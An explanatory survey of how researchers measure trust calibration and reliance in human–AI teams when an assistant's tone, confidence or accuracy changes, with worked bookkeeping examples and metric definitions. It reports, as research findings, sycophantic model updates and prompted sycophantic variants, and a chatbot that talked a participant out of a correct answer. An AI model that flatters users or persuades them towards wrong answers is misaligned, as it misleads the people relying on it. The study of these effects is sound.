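# Measuring trust calibration in human–AI teams when the AI's behaviour changes

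## Trust, reliance and calibration: the basic ideas

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an AI system and how much the system deserves that trust. The idea comes from research on industrial automation, where designers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on their machines. Researchers now apply it to people who make decisions with advice from an AI in fields such as medicine, law enforcement and finance. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a human–AI team as at least one person and one AI agent working towards a shared goal, with different roles and some dependence on each other. In the usual experiment, the team is one AI that advises and one person who decides.

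People trusted some machines too much and others too little long before AI assistants existed. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the controllers' potential benefit.

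AI assistants add a difficulty because their developers keep changing them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's Instant models between 22 January and 28 May 2026. Gangwar's *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (2026) reports another in June. OpenAI began to withdraw an April 2025 update after three days because it had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

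Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI assistant every day whether to enter a cost as a running expense or as an asset. The developer then retunes the assistant, meaning it deliberately changes the assistant's behaviour, for instance by further training or by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation begins). The assistant becomes more pleasant to deal with but is right exactly as often as before, and after a few weeks the bookkeeper trusts it more.

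To find out whether the change did harm, an investigator would need to know how often the assistant was right before and after the change, which of its answers the bookkeeper followed, how many of the final entries were correct, and how much the bookkeeper trusted the assistant at each point. Testing the assistant alone would not be enough, because its accuracy has not changed.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

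Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable (has something to lose). The agent may be a person or a machine. Tielman and colleagues point out that someone with perfect knowledge of the other party can act on that knowledge and does not need trust, and that trust matters only when the person sees some risk.

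A volunteer in an experiment who loses nothing by a wrong answer is hardly vulnerable, so a trust rating from a low-stakes task may be a weak guide to trust in a job. The problem is common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In about half of them, the researchers acknowledged the limits of recruiting lay people for tasks far from their expertise or interests.

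Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See separated these uses with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the person's behaviour in response to the AI's advice, such as following or overriding it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves. Someone else may have to rely on a system that they do not much trust. A researcher who counted every act of reliance as trust would mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for effects of trust.

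People's reported trust in AI can be higher or lower than their behaviour suggests. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people reported trusting an AI system but did not use it. It also cites a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted teaching assistants and instructors, whose experience they respected, more than AI, but relied more on AI, partly because social barriers made it harder to ask a person. This evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it suggests why trust and reliance differ but does not establish how often they do.

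Trustworthiness is how much the AI deserves trust. Everett and colleagues separate actual from perceived trustworthiness, because a system can have either without the other. People form impressions of machines, as they do of each other, from a few cues, some of them irrelevant, and a friendlier tone could well be one of the irrelevant ones. Broadly defined, trustworthiness includes honesty, good intentions and respect for privacy as well as competence. Most experimenters narrow it to accuracy on the task, which they can measure, but a capable but deceptive system would score well by that definition.

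Some philosophers object to the phrase "trust in AI" because they think trust requires a partner capable of good will or of responding to obligations. They hold that people can only rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues answer that people may treat AI systems as things to trust even if these philosophers are right, and they cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That answer is enough for the purposes of measurement, because the attitude affects people's decisions whatever it is called.

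### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability by three properties. The most general is calibration, the overall match. On a graph with the AI's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side, trust equals capability on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent what Lee and See call overtrust, where the person trusts the AI more than it merits, and points below it represent distrust.

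Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a person uses two assistants, one right 60% of the time and the other 90%, and trusts each as if it were right 75% of the time. The person's trust matches the average accuracy of the two assistants but does not distinguish between them, so the person is likely to accept too much from the weaker assistant and too little from the stronger one.

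Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, a person's trust differs by task, so the bookkeeper might trust the assistant with depreciation sums but doubt it on new tax rules. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust follows changes in the system's capability as they happen, rather than reflecting only its long-run average. Specificity matters when the assistant is retuned, because the trust a user built with the old version may not fit the new one.

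In Lee and See's account, resolution is poor when trust changes too little as capability changes. Here, the bookkeeper's trust has risen although the assistant's capability did not change. On the graph this is a step straight up, which may lead towards the diagonal or away from it. If the bookkeeper had trusted the assistant too little, they would now be better calibrated, though for a poor reason.

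These ideas assume that somebody knows how often the AI is right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that for many real decisions nobody does. In their example, an AI tool correctly tells a hiker that the left path is shorter as a storm approaches. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker had good reason to trust the tool on distance, but distance was only one of the things that mattered. Benk and Sokol add that calibration needs a stable standard for judging the AI, which the AI may shift by changing what its user believes or wants. They accept that the concept is useful for well-defined problems. Experimenters mostly study such problems, using questions with known answers, so their findings apply with most confidence to similar decisions.

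### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) includes conversations that show both. One participant over-relied on a chatbot that had argued for the correct answer in four conversations and then, in the fifth, talked the participant out of a correct answer. Another under-relied by keeping a wrong answer even though the chatbot had correctly explained the right one.

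Both terms apply to single decisions, and a good overall record can hide either. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time will make few mistakes, but will over-rely every time the AI is wrong. Raees and Papangelis likewise note that a user who simply complies with a highly accurate system performs well without relying appropriately. That user lacks discrimination, the ability to tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

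### Why one measure is not enough

Suppose the bookkeeper asks 100 questions before the retuning and 100 after it, and the assistant is right on 80 each time. Each question has only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice produces a correct decision. The table gives invented figures for the period before the retuning and for three possible results of it.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct final decisions (of 100) |
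|---|---|---|---|
| Before the retuning | 60 | 5 | 75 |
| After, result A | 76 | 6 | 90 |
| After, result B | 62 | 17 | 65 |
| After, result C | 72 | 17 | 75 |

The bookkeeper might report the same rise in trust in all three cases, so a trust score alone could not distinguish result A from result B. The retuning helped in result A, because the bookkeeper had been rejecting a lot of sound advice and now accepts most of it, but it did harm in result B.

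In result C, team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is 75% before and after the retuning, so a researcher who recorded only accuracy would conclude that the retuning had no effect. But the bookkeeper's cases of under-reliance fell from 20 to 8, while cases of over-reliance rose from 5 to 17. If entering a cost wrongly on the assistant's advice is more expensive than rejecting correct advice, the firm is worse off.

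Even a full count of followed and rejected advice does not show why the bookkeeper's behaviour changed. They may have followed the assistant more often because of greater trust, harder questions that month or a lack of time. To link the change in behaviour to a change in trust, a researcher has to measure trust as well. Measuring trust alone is not enough either. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, notes that much research measures trust by general self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and what the system can actually do. A user may rate an AI highly merely because it tends to agree with them.

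A combined design records both team accuracy and trust ratings for the same people. Trust ratings are less common than accuracy scores, even in studies of appropriate reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, while five used a trust-in-automation measure and four used another rating of perceived trust.

### A typical trial

Most of these experiments follow a pattern called the judge–advisor system, in which a person (the judge) hears advice and then makes the decision. The participant first answers a question alone and often rates their confidence. Jones and colleagues, for example, asked participants 30 two-option reasoning questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100%.

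Researchers can compare this first answer with the final one. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment with teams of trivia players, each team agreed on a guess before it saw the guesses of its two AI teammates, so that the researchers could isolate the AI's effect on the team's decision. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a person who correctly agrees with the AI learned the answer from it or already knew it. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used this two-step procedure, and four, some of which ran several experiments, showed the advice together with the question. The two-step procedure is probably less realistic, because it makes participants think before they see the advice, which a busy user of an assistant may not do.

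The person then receives advice, which may be just an answer or, as in the trivia teams, an answer with a confidence score and an explanation. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed five of their questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, so they could make it right in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

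The participant then gives a final answer. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. If the participant was right at first, the AI was wrong and the final answer is wrong, this is clearly over-reliance. If all three are wrong, some researchers count the case as over-reliance, while others exclude it because the participant was already wrong before seeing the advice.

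Some researchers show participants the correct answer and others withhold it. Jones and colleagues did both, in two otherwise identical experiments. The choice matters because participants can use the correct answers to learn how often the AI is right. People at work may not get this feedback promptly. A bookkeeper, for example, may hear of a mistake only at the annual audit, or never.

Researchers also give participants a questionnaire about the AI. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made 50 predictions with advice from several AI systems, giving an answer and a confidence rating before and after the advice, and also answered questions about the AI. The researchers could therefore compare accuracy, changes of answer and opinions of the AI in the same people. Many researchers ask about trust once, after the last trial, which gives a judgement of the AI as a whole.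 Others collect case-wise ratings, each of which measures trust in a single answer. If the AI changes halfway through the experiment, a single rating at the end reflects the participant's experience of both versions, so the researcher also needs at least one rating from before the change to see whether trust changed.

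## How studies change the AI's behaviour

Researchers can change an AI's behaviour by writing its answers in advance, altering the confidence it reports, moving the threshold for raising an alert, giving it new instructions or training it further. Writing the answers gives them the most control, while new instructions and further training are closer to what developers do to their products. Each method can also alter something the researchers meant to keep constant, so a difference in trust may have more than one cause.

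### Scripted advice

With scripted advice, the researchers decide beforehand which questions the AI will get wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave participants eight hard medical questions, each with an answer that a language model had written earlier. Four answers were right and four were wrong. All participants saw the same answers, and only the display of the AI's uncertainty differed between groups.

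Scripting the AI's answers removes chance differences in how accurate it appears to each participant. If an AI is right 70% of the time on average and each participant asks it ten questions, about 15% of participants will see it get nine or ten right by chance, and they will have good reason to think it better than it is. A script can give every participant exactly seven right answers.

But the scripted errors may not resemble the AI's own. A real assistant might fail mostly on obscure questions, whereas carelessly scripted errors could be ones anyone would spot. Wrong answers may also come with weaker arguments. Jones and colleagues found that their chatbots struggled to defend some of the false answers coherently. Participants who received more wrong advice may therefore also have received worse reasoning, and either could have lowered their trust. In one experiment the researchers also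 tried one-line hints that only named an answer, which avoids this problem but is much less like a conversation.

### Confidence scores and decision thresholds

Researchers can change the confidence an AI states without changing its answers. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) kept an AI's accuracy at 70% and set its average stated confidence at 60%, 70% or 80%. Participants may still treat the stated confidence as a clue to accuracy. When the researchers told a second set of participants about the mismatch and gave them feedback, these participants trusted both the AI's predictions and its confidence scores less, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

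A decision threshold is the score at which an AI raises an alert, and developers can move it without retraining the model. Suppose an AI checks 100 invoices for a bookkeeper, and 20 of them contain errors. At a high threshold, it flags 12 faulty invoices and 2 sound ones, so it misses 8 errors and raises 2 false alarms. At a lower threshold, it flags 18 faulty invoices and 8 sound ones, so it misses 2 errors and raises 8 false alarms. Accuracy is 90% both times, but lowering the threshold changes the type of error, raises the number of alerts from 14 to 26, and reduces the share of alerts that are correct from 86% to 69%. If the bookkeeper's trust falls, the cause may be the false alarms or the extra work.

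### New instructions and further training

A system prompt is the easiest way to change a real model's behaviour, but an instruction to be agreeable may alter the model's tone, reply length and willingness to correct the user all at once. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used prompts to create more and less sycophantic versions of one model, and they acknowledge that they did not separate agreement from warmth and tone.

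*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) controlled more of the conversation. Its assistant argued against an expert-recommended budget for a fictional flood barrier, using the same pre-written arguments and answer template for everyone. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. Some participants also received contextualised answers, which used analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies. Despite the shared template, contextualised answers were about 21 words longer, and both changes made the text easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and contextualisation on persuasion were no longer statistically significant. The adjustment cannot show which feature mattered, because length and readability changed together with warmth and contextualisation.

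Further training can have larger side effects. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the AI's replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five models on the result. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' across four sets of questions, which covered general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, but the difference in error rates was still 7.0 points after the researchers adjusted for length.

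To test whether any further training would have reduced accuracy in the same way, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold versions of the same conversations. These models did nearly as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the losses. Asking for warmth in the system prompt produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses. The researchers tested models, not users, but their result matters for trust research because a warm and a neutral version of a real model may well differ in accuracy unless the researcher holds the content of their answers constant.

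### Checking that the change worked

A study needs evidence that the AI behaved differently and that users noticed. Researchers can test the AI's behaviour with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On one benchmark, Naveed and Fain's most sycophantic version agreed with users' stated views 89.5% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a version prompted to put accuracy first. On general-knowledge questions that mentioned no user opinion, all versions scored between 53% and 54.3%, so the prompts had not simply made the model less knowledgeable.

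In the same tests, the mildly and strongly sycophantic versions both validated users in 94% of replies, so on that measure they were a single condition. The version without a special prompt already agreed with users 71.7% of the time, which makes it a poor stand-in for a neutral assistant.

Benchmarks cannot measure how the AI behaved with participants, who may push back or ask things that no benchmark contains. Researchers need the logs for this. They can count how often each version was right, how often it agreed with participants, and how many words it used.

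Researchers usually check that users notice the change by asking them. In the flood-barrier experiment, participants rated the warm assistants as clearly warmer than the neutral ones. But the neutral ones still averaged 4.49 on a seven-point warmth scale, so the experiment compared fairly warm assistants with warmer ones. Yazan and colleagues put these questions before the trust questionnaire, which may have made participants think about tone when they rated their trust. Asking about trust first would avoid this.

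Users can respond to a change that they do not notice. Without help, only 29% of Li and colleagues' participants recognised an underconfident AI and 26% an overconfident one, yet the altered confidence scores changed how often they took its advice. When a check shows that participants did not notice a change, the interpretation depends on what changed. If the AI's tone became warmer and trust stayed the same, the change may have been too small to test whether tone affects trust. An unnoticed drop in accuracy is a finding about calibration, provided that participants had some way to detect it.

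### A two-by-two example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether bookkeepers trust an assistant because it is right or because it is pleasant. The researcher scripts four versions of the assistant, combining two levels of accuracy (70% or 90%) with two tones (neutral or warm). The warm versions add friendly phrases to otherwise identical answers. Each participant answers 40 two-option questions with one version, learns the correct answer after each question, and rates their trust from 0 to 100 at the end. The less accurate versions are wrong on 12 questions and the more accurate ones on 4. The table gives invented average trust ratings.

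| | Neutral tone | Warm tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate | 55 | 67 | 61 |
| 90% accurate | 75 | 79 | 77 |
| Average | 65 | 73 | |

Comparing the rows shows whether trust follows accuracy. Here trust rises from 61 to 77, which is a sign of calibration. To judge whether the level of trust is right, the researcher would also have to ask how many of the 40 questions the participant thought the assistant got right, because a rating of 77 does not mean that the participant expects 77% of answers to be correct.

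The columns show that trust rises by 8 points with the warm tone although accuracy is the same, so the increase is misplaced. With a real model, the researcher could conclude this only after checking that the warmer version was equally accurate.

Trust rises with accuracy by 20 points when the tone is neutral (from 55 to 75) but by only 12 when it is warm (from 67 to 79). The interaction is the difference between these increases, 8 points. Warmth raises trust more in the less accurate assistant. This may be because it weakens the link between trust and accuracy, or because participants who already rate an assistant at 75 have less room to raise their rating. Participants' behaviour can help the researcher decide between these explanations. If they followed 5 of the 12 wrong answers from the neutral 70% version and 8 from the warm one, misplaced trust led each of them to make three more wrong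 decisions.

Changes to an AI's behaviour can interact in unexpected ways. In the flood-barrier experiment, warmth alone and contextualisation alone each made the assistant less persuasive, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. A researcher who had tested warmth only with explanations that weren't contextualised would have concluded that warmth reduces persuasion.

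### Choices that can decide the result

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers and found large differences in how researchers set up their experiments. Several of these differences could change the result of the bookkeeping example.

Studies differ in whether the same people use every version of the AI. If each version has different users, they cannot carry impressions from one version to another. Vereschak and colleagues counted 43 studies with this design. It needs more participants, because people differ widely in how much they trust any AI. If the same people use all versions, each person provides their own baseline, but someone who has just used a 90% accurate version may judge a 70% accurate one harshly. To reduce this effect, researchers can vary the order or leave a few days between versions. In a study of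 a software update, the effect of earlier impressions is part of what is being studied, so the same people should use the old version and then the new. Such a study also needs a group whose assistant does not change, so that the researcher can separate the effect of the update from that of growing familiarity.

Studies also differ in whether participants answer before they see the advice, as in the judge–advisor system. Only 14 studies in this older survey used that order, while 46 simply showed a recommendation for participants to follow or reject. A compulsory first answer is less realistic, as Vereschak and colleagues also note, and it could hide part of the effect of tone. If warmth mainly sways people who have not yet thought about the question, its effect would look smaller than it is in ordinary use.

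The questions must also be hard enough that good or bad advice can noticeably affect people's answers. Jones and colleagues tested theirs beforehand on 90 students, who averaged 47% correct, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

Feedback on correctness may matter most. Jones and colleagues found that an AI's track record affected reliance only when participants learned the correct answers. However, they cite earlier research in which people adapted to human advisers without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. If the bookkeeping researcher withheld the correct answers, the 16-point effect of accuracy would probably shrink while the effect of tone remained. Bookkeepers would then seem to care only about tone, when tone was the only information they had. The order of the errors matters too, because an early mistake can lower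 trust for a long time. A script should therefore place the errors at random or in the same positions for every version.

Participants had little at stake in most of the surveyed studies. Of 65 quantitative studies, 20 used real incentives, such as money or a delay after each wrong decision, and most relied on virtual ones, such as game points or a simulated accident. In one simulated emergency evacuation, participants rated the scenario's credibility at 1.5 out of 7. Twelve studies put nothing at stake. Vereschak and colleagues argue that without vulnerability a study measures confidence in the AI rather than trust. They link the missing vulnerability to a lack of definitions, since only 22 of the 83 papers defined trust and few of those definitions mentioned vulnerability.

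Higher stakes do not necessarily remove the influence of bad advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) varied the stakes and whether people received AI advice. Higher stakes raised accuracy by six or seven percentage points, but AI advice lowered it by 16 to 18 points whether the stakes were low or high. Effects found with low stakes may therefore be worth taking seriously, though one experiment cannot show this for every task.

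Small samples make effects hard to detect, especially interactions. Suppose trust ratings in the bookkeeping example have a standard deviation of 20 points and 100 people use each version. The standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is then 20/√100 = 2 points for the effect of tone and 2 × 20/√100 = 4 points for the interaction. Both effects are 8 points in the table, so the effect of tone is four times its standard error and fairly secure, while the interaction is only twice its standard error. To reduce the interaction's standard error to 2 points, the researcher would need 400 people per version.

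Many studies are far smaller than that, and the median in the survey was 48 participants in total. Even the flood-barrier experiment, with 407 participants, had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it was at least 0.24 in standardised units. Yazan and colleagues reported an interaction of 0.20. Underpowered studies tend to overstate the effects they detect, so the result needs repeating with a larger sample.

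### When a choice counts as an error

Researchers often conclude from such experiments that people rely on AI badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, a paper later retitled *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that many of them are not entitled to say so. In their view, researchers can call a choice flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know their options, the possible states of the world, how the advice relates to those states, and the scoring rule, which sets what each outcome earns or costs. A rational participant would then choose the action *a* with the highest expected score:

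expected score of *a* = Σ *q*(θ) × *S*(*a*, θ)

Here θ is a possible state of the world, *q*(θ) is its probability once the participant has seen the advice, and *S*(*a*, θ) is the score for taking action *a* in that state.

In one of their examples, participants decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns 0.5 if the flight is on time and loses 1 if it is late. Declining loses 0.5 if the flight is on time and earns 0.8 if it is late. If the probability of a delay is *p*, booking is worth 0.5 − 1.5*p* on average and declining is worth 1.3*p* − 0.5, so booking is better whenever *p* is below about 36%. Someone who books at a 30% risk has therefore chosen well even if the flight is late. Participants cannot work out this threshold unless they know the scores.

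The argument applies to over-reliance. Suppose a participant is right 60% of the time alone, knows that the AI is right 70% of the time, and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to follow the AI every time. In 100 questions, this participant will follow about 30 wrong answers, and a researcher will count each one as over-reliance even though the participant had no better policy available.

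Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of these studies gave participants enough information in at least one condition to support such conclusions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants. Some studies also told participants how accurate the AI had been in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

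This standard is awkward for studies of calibration, because a researcher who announces that the assistant is 70% accurate tells participants what they were supposed to find out. Giving feedback after each question is a reasonable compromise, but participants should then be compared with what a rational person could have learned from the same questions. As Hullman and colleagues note, participants learn little from a single question, so such studies need many.

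Less complete experiments can still be informative. Outside the laboratory, people seldom know how accurate an assistant is on their kind of question, and they are not given a scoring rule. A study can usefully describe what people do in that position even if it cannot establish what they should have done. Hullman and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a randomised experiment can show that an AI changed people's accuracy, and they see a place for descriptive research as long as researchers do not call participants' decisions biased. They are less willing to accept that vague instructions make an experiment realistic, because people at work have their own goals, while participants with vague instructions have to guess what the researcher wants.

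The description is often enough for a developer deciding whether to keep a change. If the assistant becomes warmer and bookkeepers then follow three more of its twelve wrong answers than before, the developer has a reason to undo the change, whether or not the bookkeepers reasoned badly.

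## Measuring team accuracy and reliance

To find out whether an AI helps people decide, a researcher needs three accuracies from the same cases: the person's alone, the AI's alone, and the team's. A team shows complementarity if it is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. The amount is

complementarity = team accuracy − the higher of the person's and the AI's accuracy

Suppose a bookkeeper working alone gets 70 of 100 two-option cases right, and an assistant gets 80 right. The developer offers two versions of the assistant that give the same answers, but version B argues for them more persuasively. The table gives invented figures for how often the bookkeeper's final answer matches the assistant's.

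| Before the advice | Cases | Final answer matches version A | Final answer matches version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the assistant right | 24 | 18 | 22 |
| Only the bookkeeper right | 14 | 7 | 13 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The bookkeeper always keeps an answer that the assistant shares, so the advice matters only in the 38 cases where they disagree. With version A the team gets 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 cases right, and with version B it gets 56 + 22 + 1 = 79. Because version B is more persuasive, the team gets right four more of the cases that only the assistant had right, but six fewer of those that only the bookkeeper had right.

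Complementarity is therefore 1 point with version A and −1 point with version B. With either version, the team scores higher than the bookkeeper's 70 alone, so a researcher who had not tested the assistant alone would miss that the firm could score higher still by accepting version B's answers unchecked.

Both baselines are easy to get wrong. In the judge–advisor procedure, the person's first answer is used to measure their accuracy alone, but someone who knows that advice is coming may not try very hard, which makes the AI look more helpful than it is. Using a separate group that never sees advice avoids this problem. The AI's accuracy has to be measured on the cases in the study, which may be much harder or easier than those in its published tests.

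### How often teams beat their better member

On average, human–AI teams in published experiments do not achieve complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the gain over people alone augmentation, and accept that it is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

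The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams gained 0.46 over their better member when that was the person, and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people alone classified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73% and the team 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people managed 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The difference may also arise partly because the person made the final decision in over 95% of these systems. A person who was better than the AI could ignore it and still match the better member's performance, whereas a weaker person had to defer often to do so.

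Results also varied by type of task. Teams lost 0.27 on tasks that required choosing between set options, the kind most studies of trust calibration use. They gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, but this estimate came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

Much of that research used older AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, screen them and extract the figures. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so the larger shortfall does not show that teams have got worse.

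Only 171 of the 1,955 results (9%) included a test of the AI alone, so the estimate of complementarity is based on a small and perhaps unusual part of the literature. The pooled figures also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics.

The poor average may partly reflect how researchers run their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical study had one session of 30 trials with no practice. Complementarity averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different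 from zero. The gap was larger when the AI explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. People may need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. However, none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could account for the pattern. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do vary it.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

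The simplest measure of how people used the advice is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions

The bookkeeper's agreement rate rose from 87% with version A to 97% with version B, while accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. Most of this agreement would exist without the advice, because the bookkeeper and the assistant gave the same answer in 62 cases before the bookkeeper saw any advice. Someone who ignored the assistant completely would therefore have an agreement rate of 62%. That rate would be higher on easier questions, which both would usually get right.

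The switch rate leaves out these cases:

switch rate = changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the AI's

The switch rate is 25/38, or 66%, with version A and 35/38, or 92%, with version B. It measures influence better than the agreement rate does, but some people would have changed their minds anyway on a second look. A researcher can estimate how many by asking a control group to reconsider without advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported an agreement rate and eight a switch rate. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

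For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the bookkeeper first puts a tax bill at £1,000, the assistant says £1,400 and the bookkeeper settles on £1,300, the weight of advice is 300/400 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. (The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down.)

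The ratio can become very large when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the assistant had said £1,010 and the bookkeeper had settled on £1,100 for some other reason, the weight would be 10, and a few such values can dominate an average. The ratio is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate, and negative if the person moves away from the advice. Researchers therefore need a rule for extreme values, and the choice of rule can affect the result. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and AI judgements, counts a move away from the AI's answer as no acceptance. An average can also hide differences between people, since a mean weight of 0.5 could come from a sample in which everyone moved halfway to the advice or one in which half adopted it and half ignored it.

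### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To include the correctness of the advice, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their right answer ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

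The two measures exclude cases where the person and the AI gave the same first answer, because nobody can tell from such a case whom the person relied on. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and a person with perfect judgement would score 1 on both.

With version A, the bookkeeper's relative AI reliance is 18/24 = 75% and relative self-reliance is 7/14 = 50%. With version B they are 22/24 = 92% and 1/14 = 7%. The bookkeeper has become better at accepting help and much worse at resisting mistakes. In a two-option task where people keep the answers that the AI shares, the two measures determine team accuracy:

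team accuracy = both right + relative AI reliance × only AI right + relative self-reliance × only person right

For version A this is 56 + 0.75 × 24 + 0.50 × 14 = 81. The formula shows why a more persuasive AI can raise or lower accuracy. If, in disagreements, people followed right and wrong advice more often by the same number of percentage points, team accuracy would rise here, because the assistant is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements. Version B lowers accuracy because, in disagreements, people follow its right advice 17 percentage points more often than version A's, but its wrong advice 43 points more often.

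A reliance measure can also show a change before team accuracy does. If every decision were independent, a researcher would need about 3,200 decisions per version for a fall in team accuracy from 81% to 79% to be twice its standard error. The increase in how often people followed wrong advice, from 7 to 13 of 14 cases, is already almost three times its standard error.

Real changes to an AI's output have produced a similar trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case. Relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with intervals of 0.3% to 32.9% for the increase and 1.0% to 24.6% for the decrease.

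Either measure can mislead when read alone. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI. For half of them, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer. In the group without highlighting, relative self-reliance was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues interpreted as a sign that participants could often recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%, so participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer about as often when it was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%). They were reluctant to switch at all and hardly told good advice from bad.

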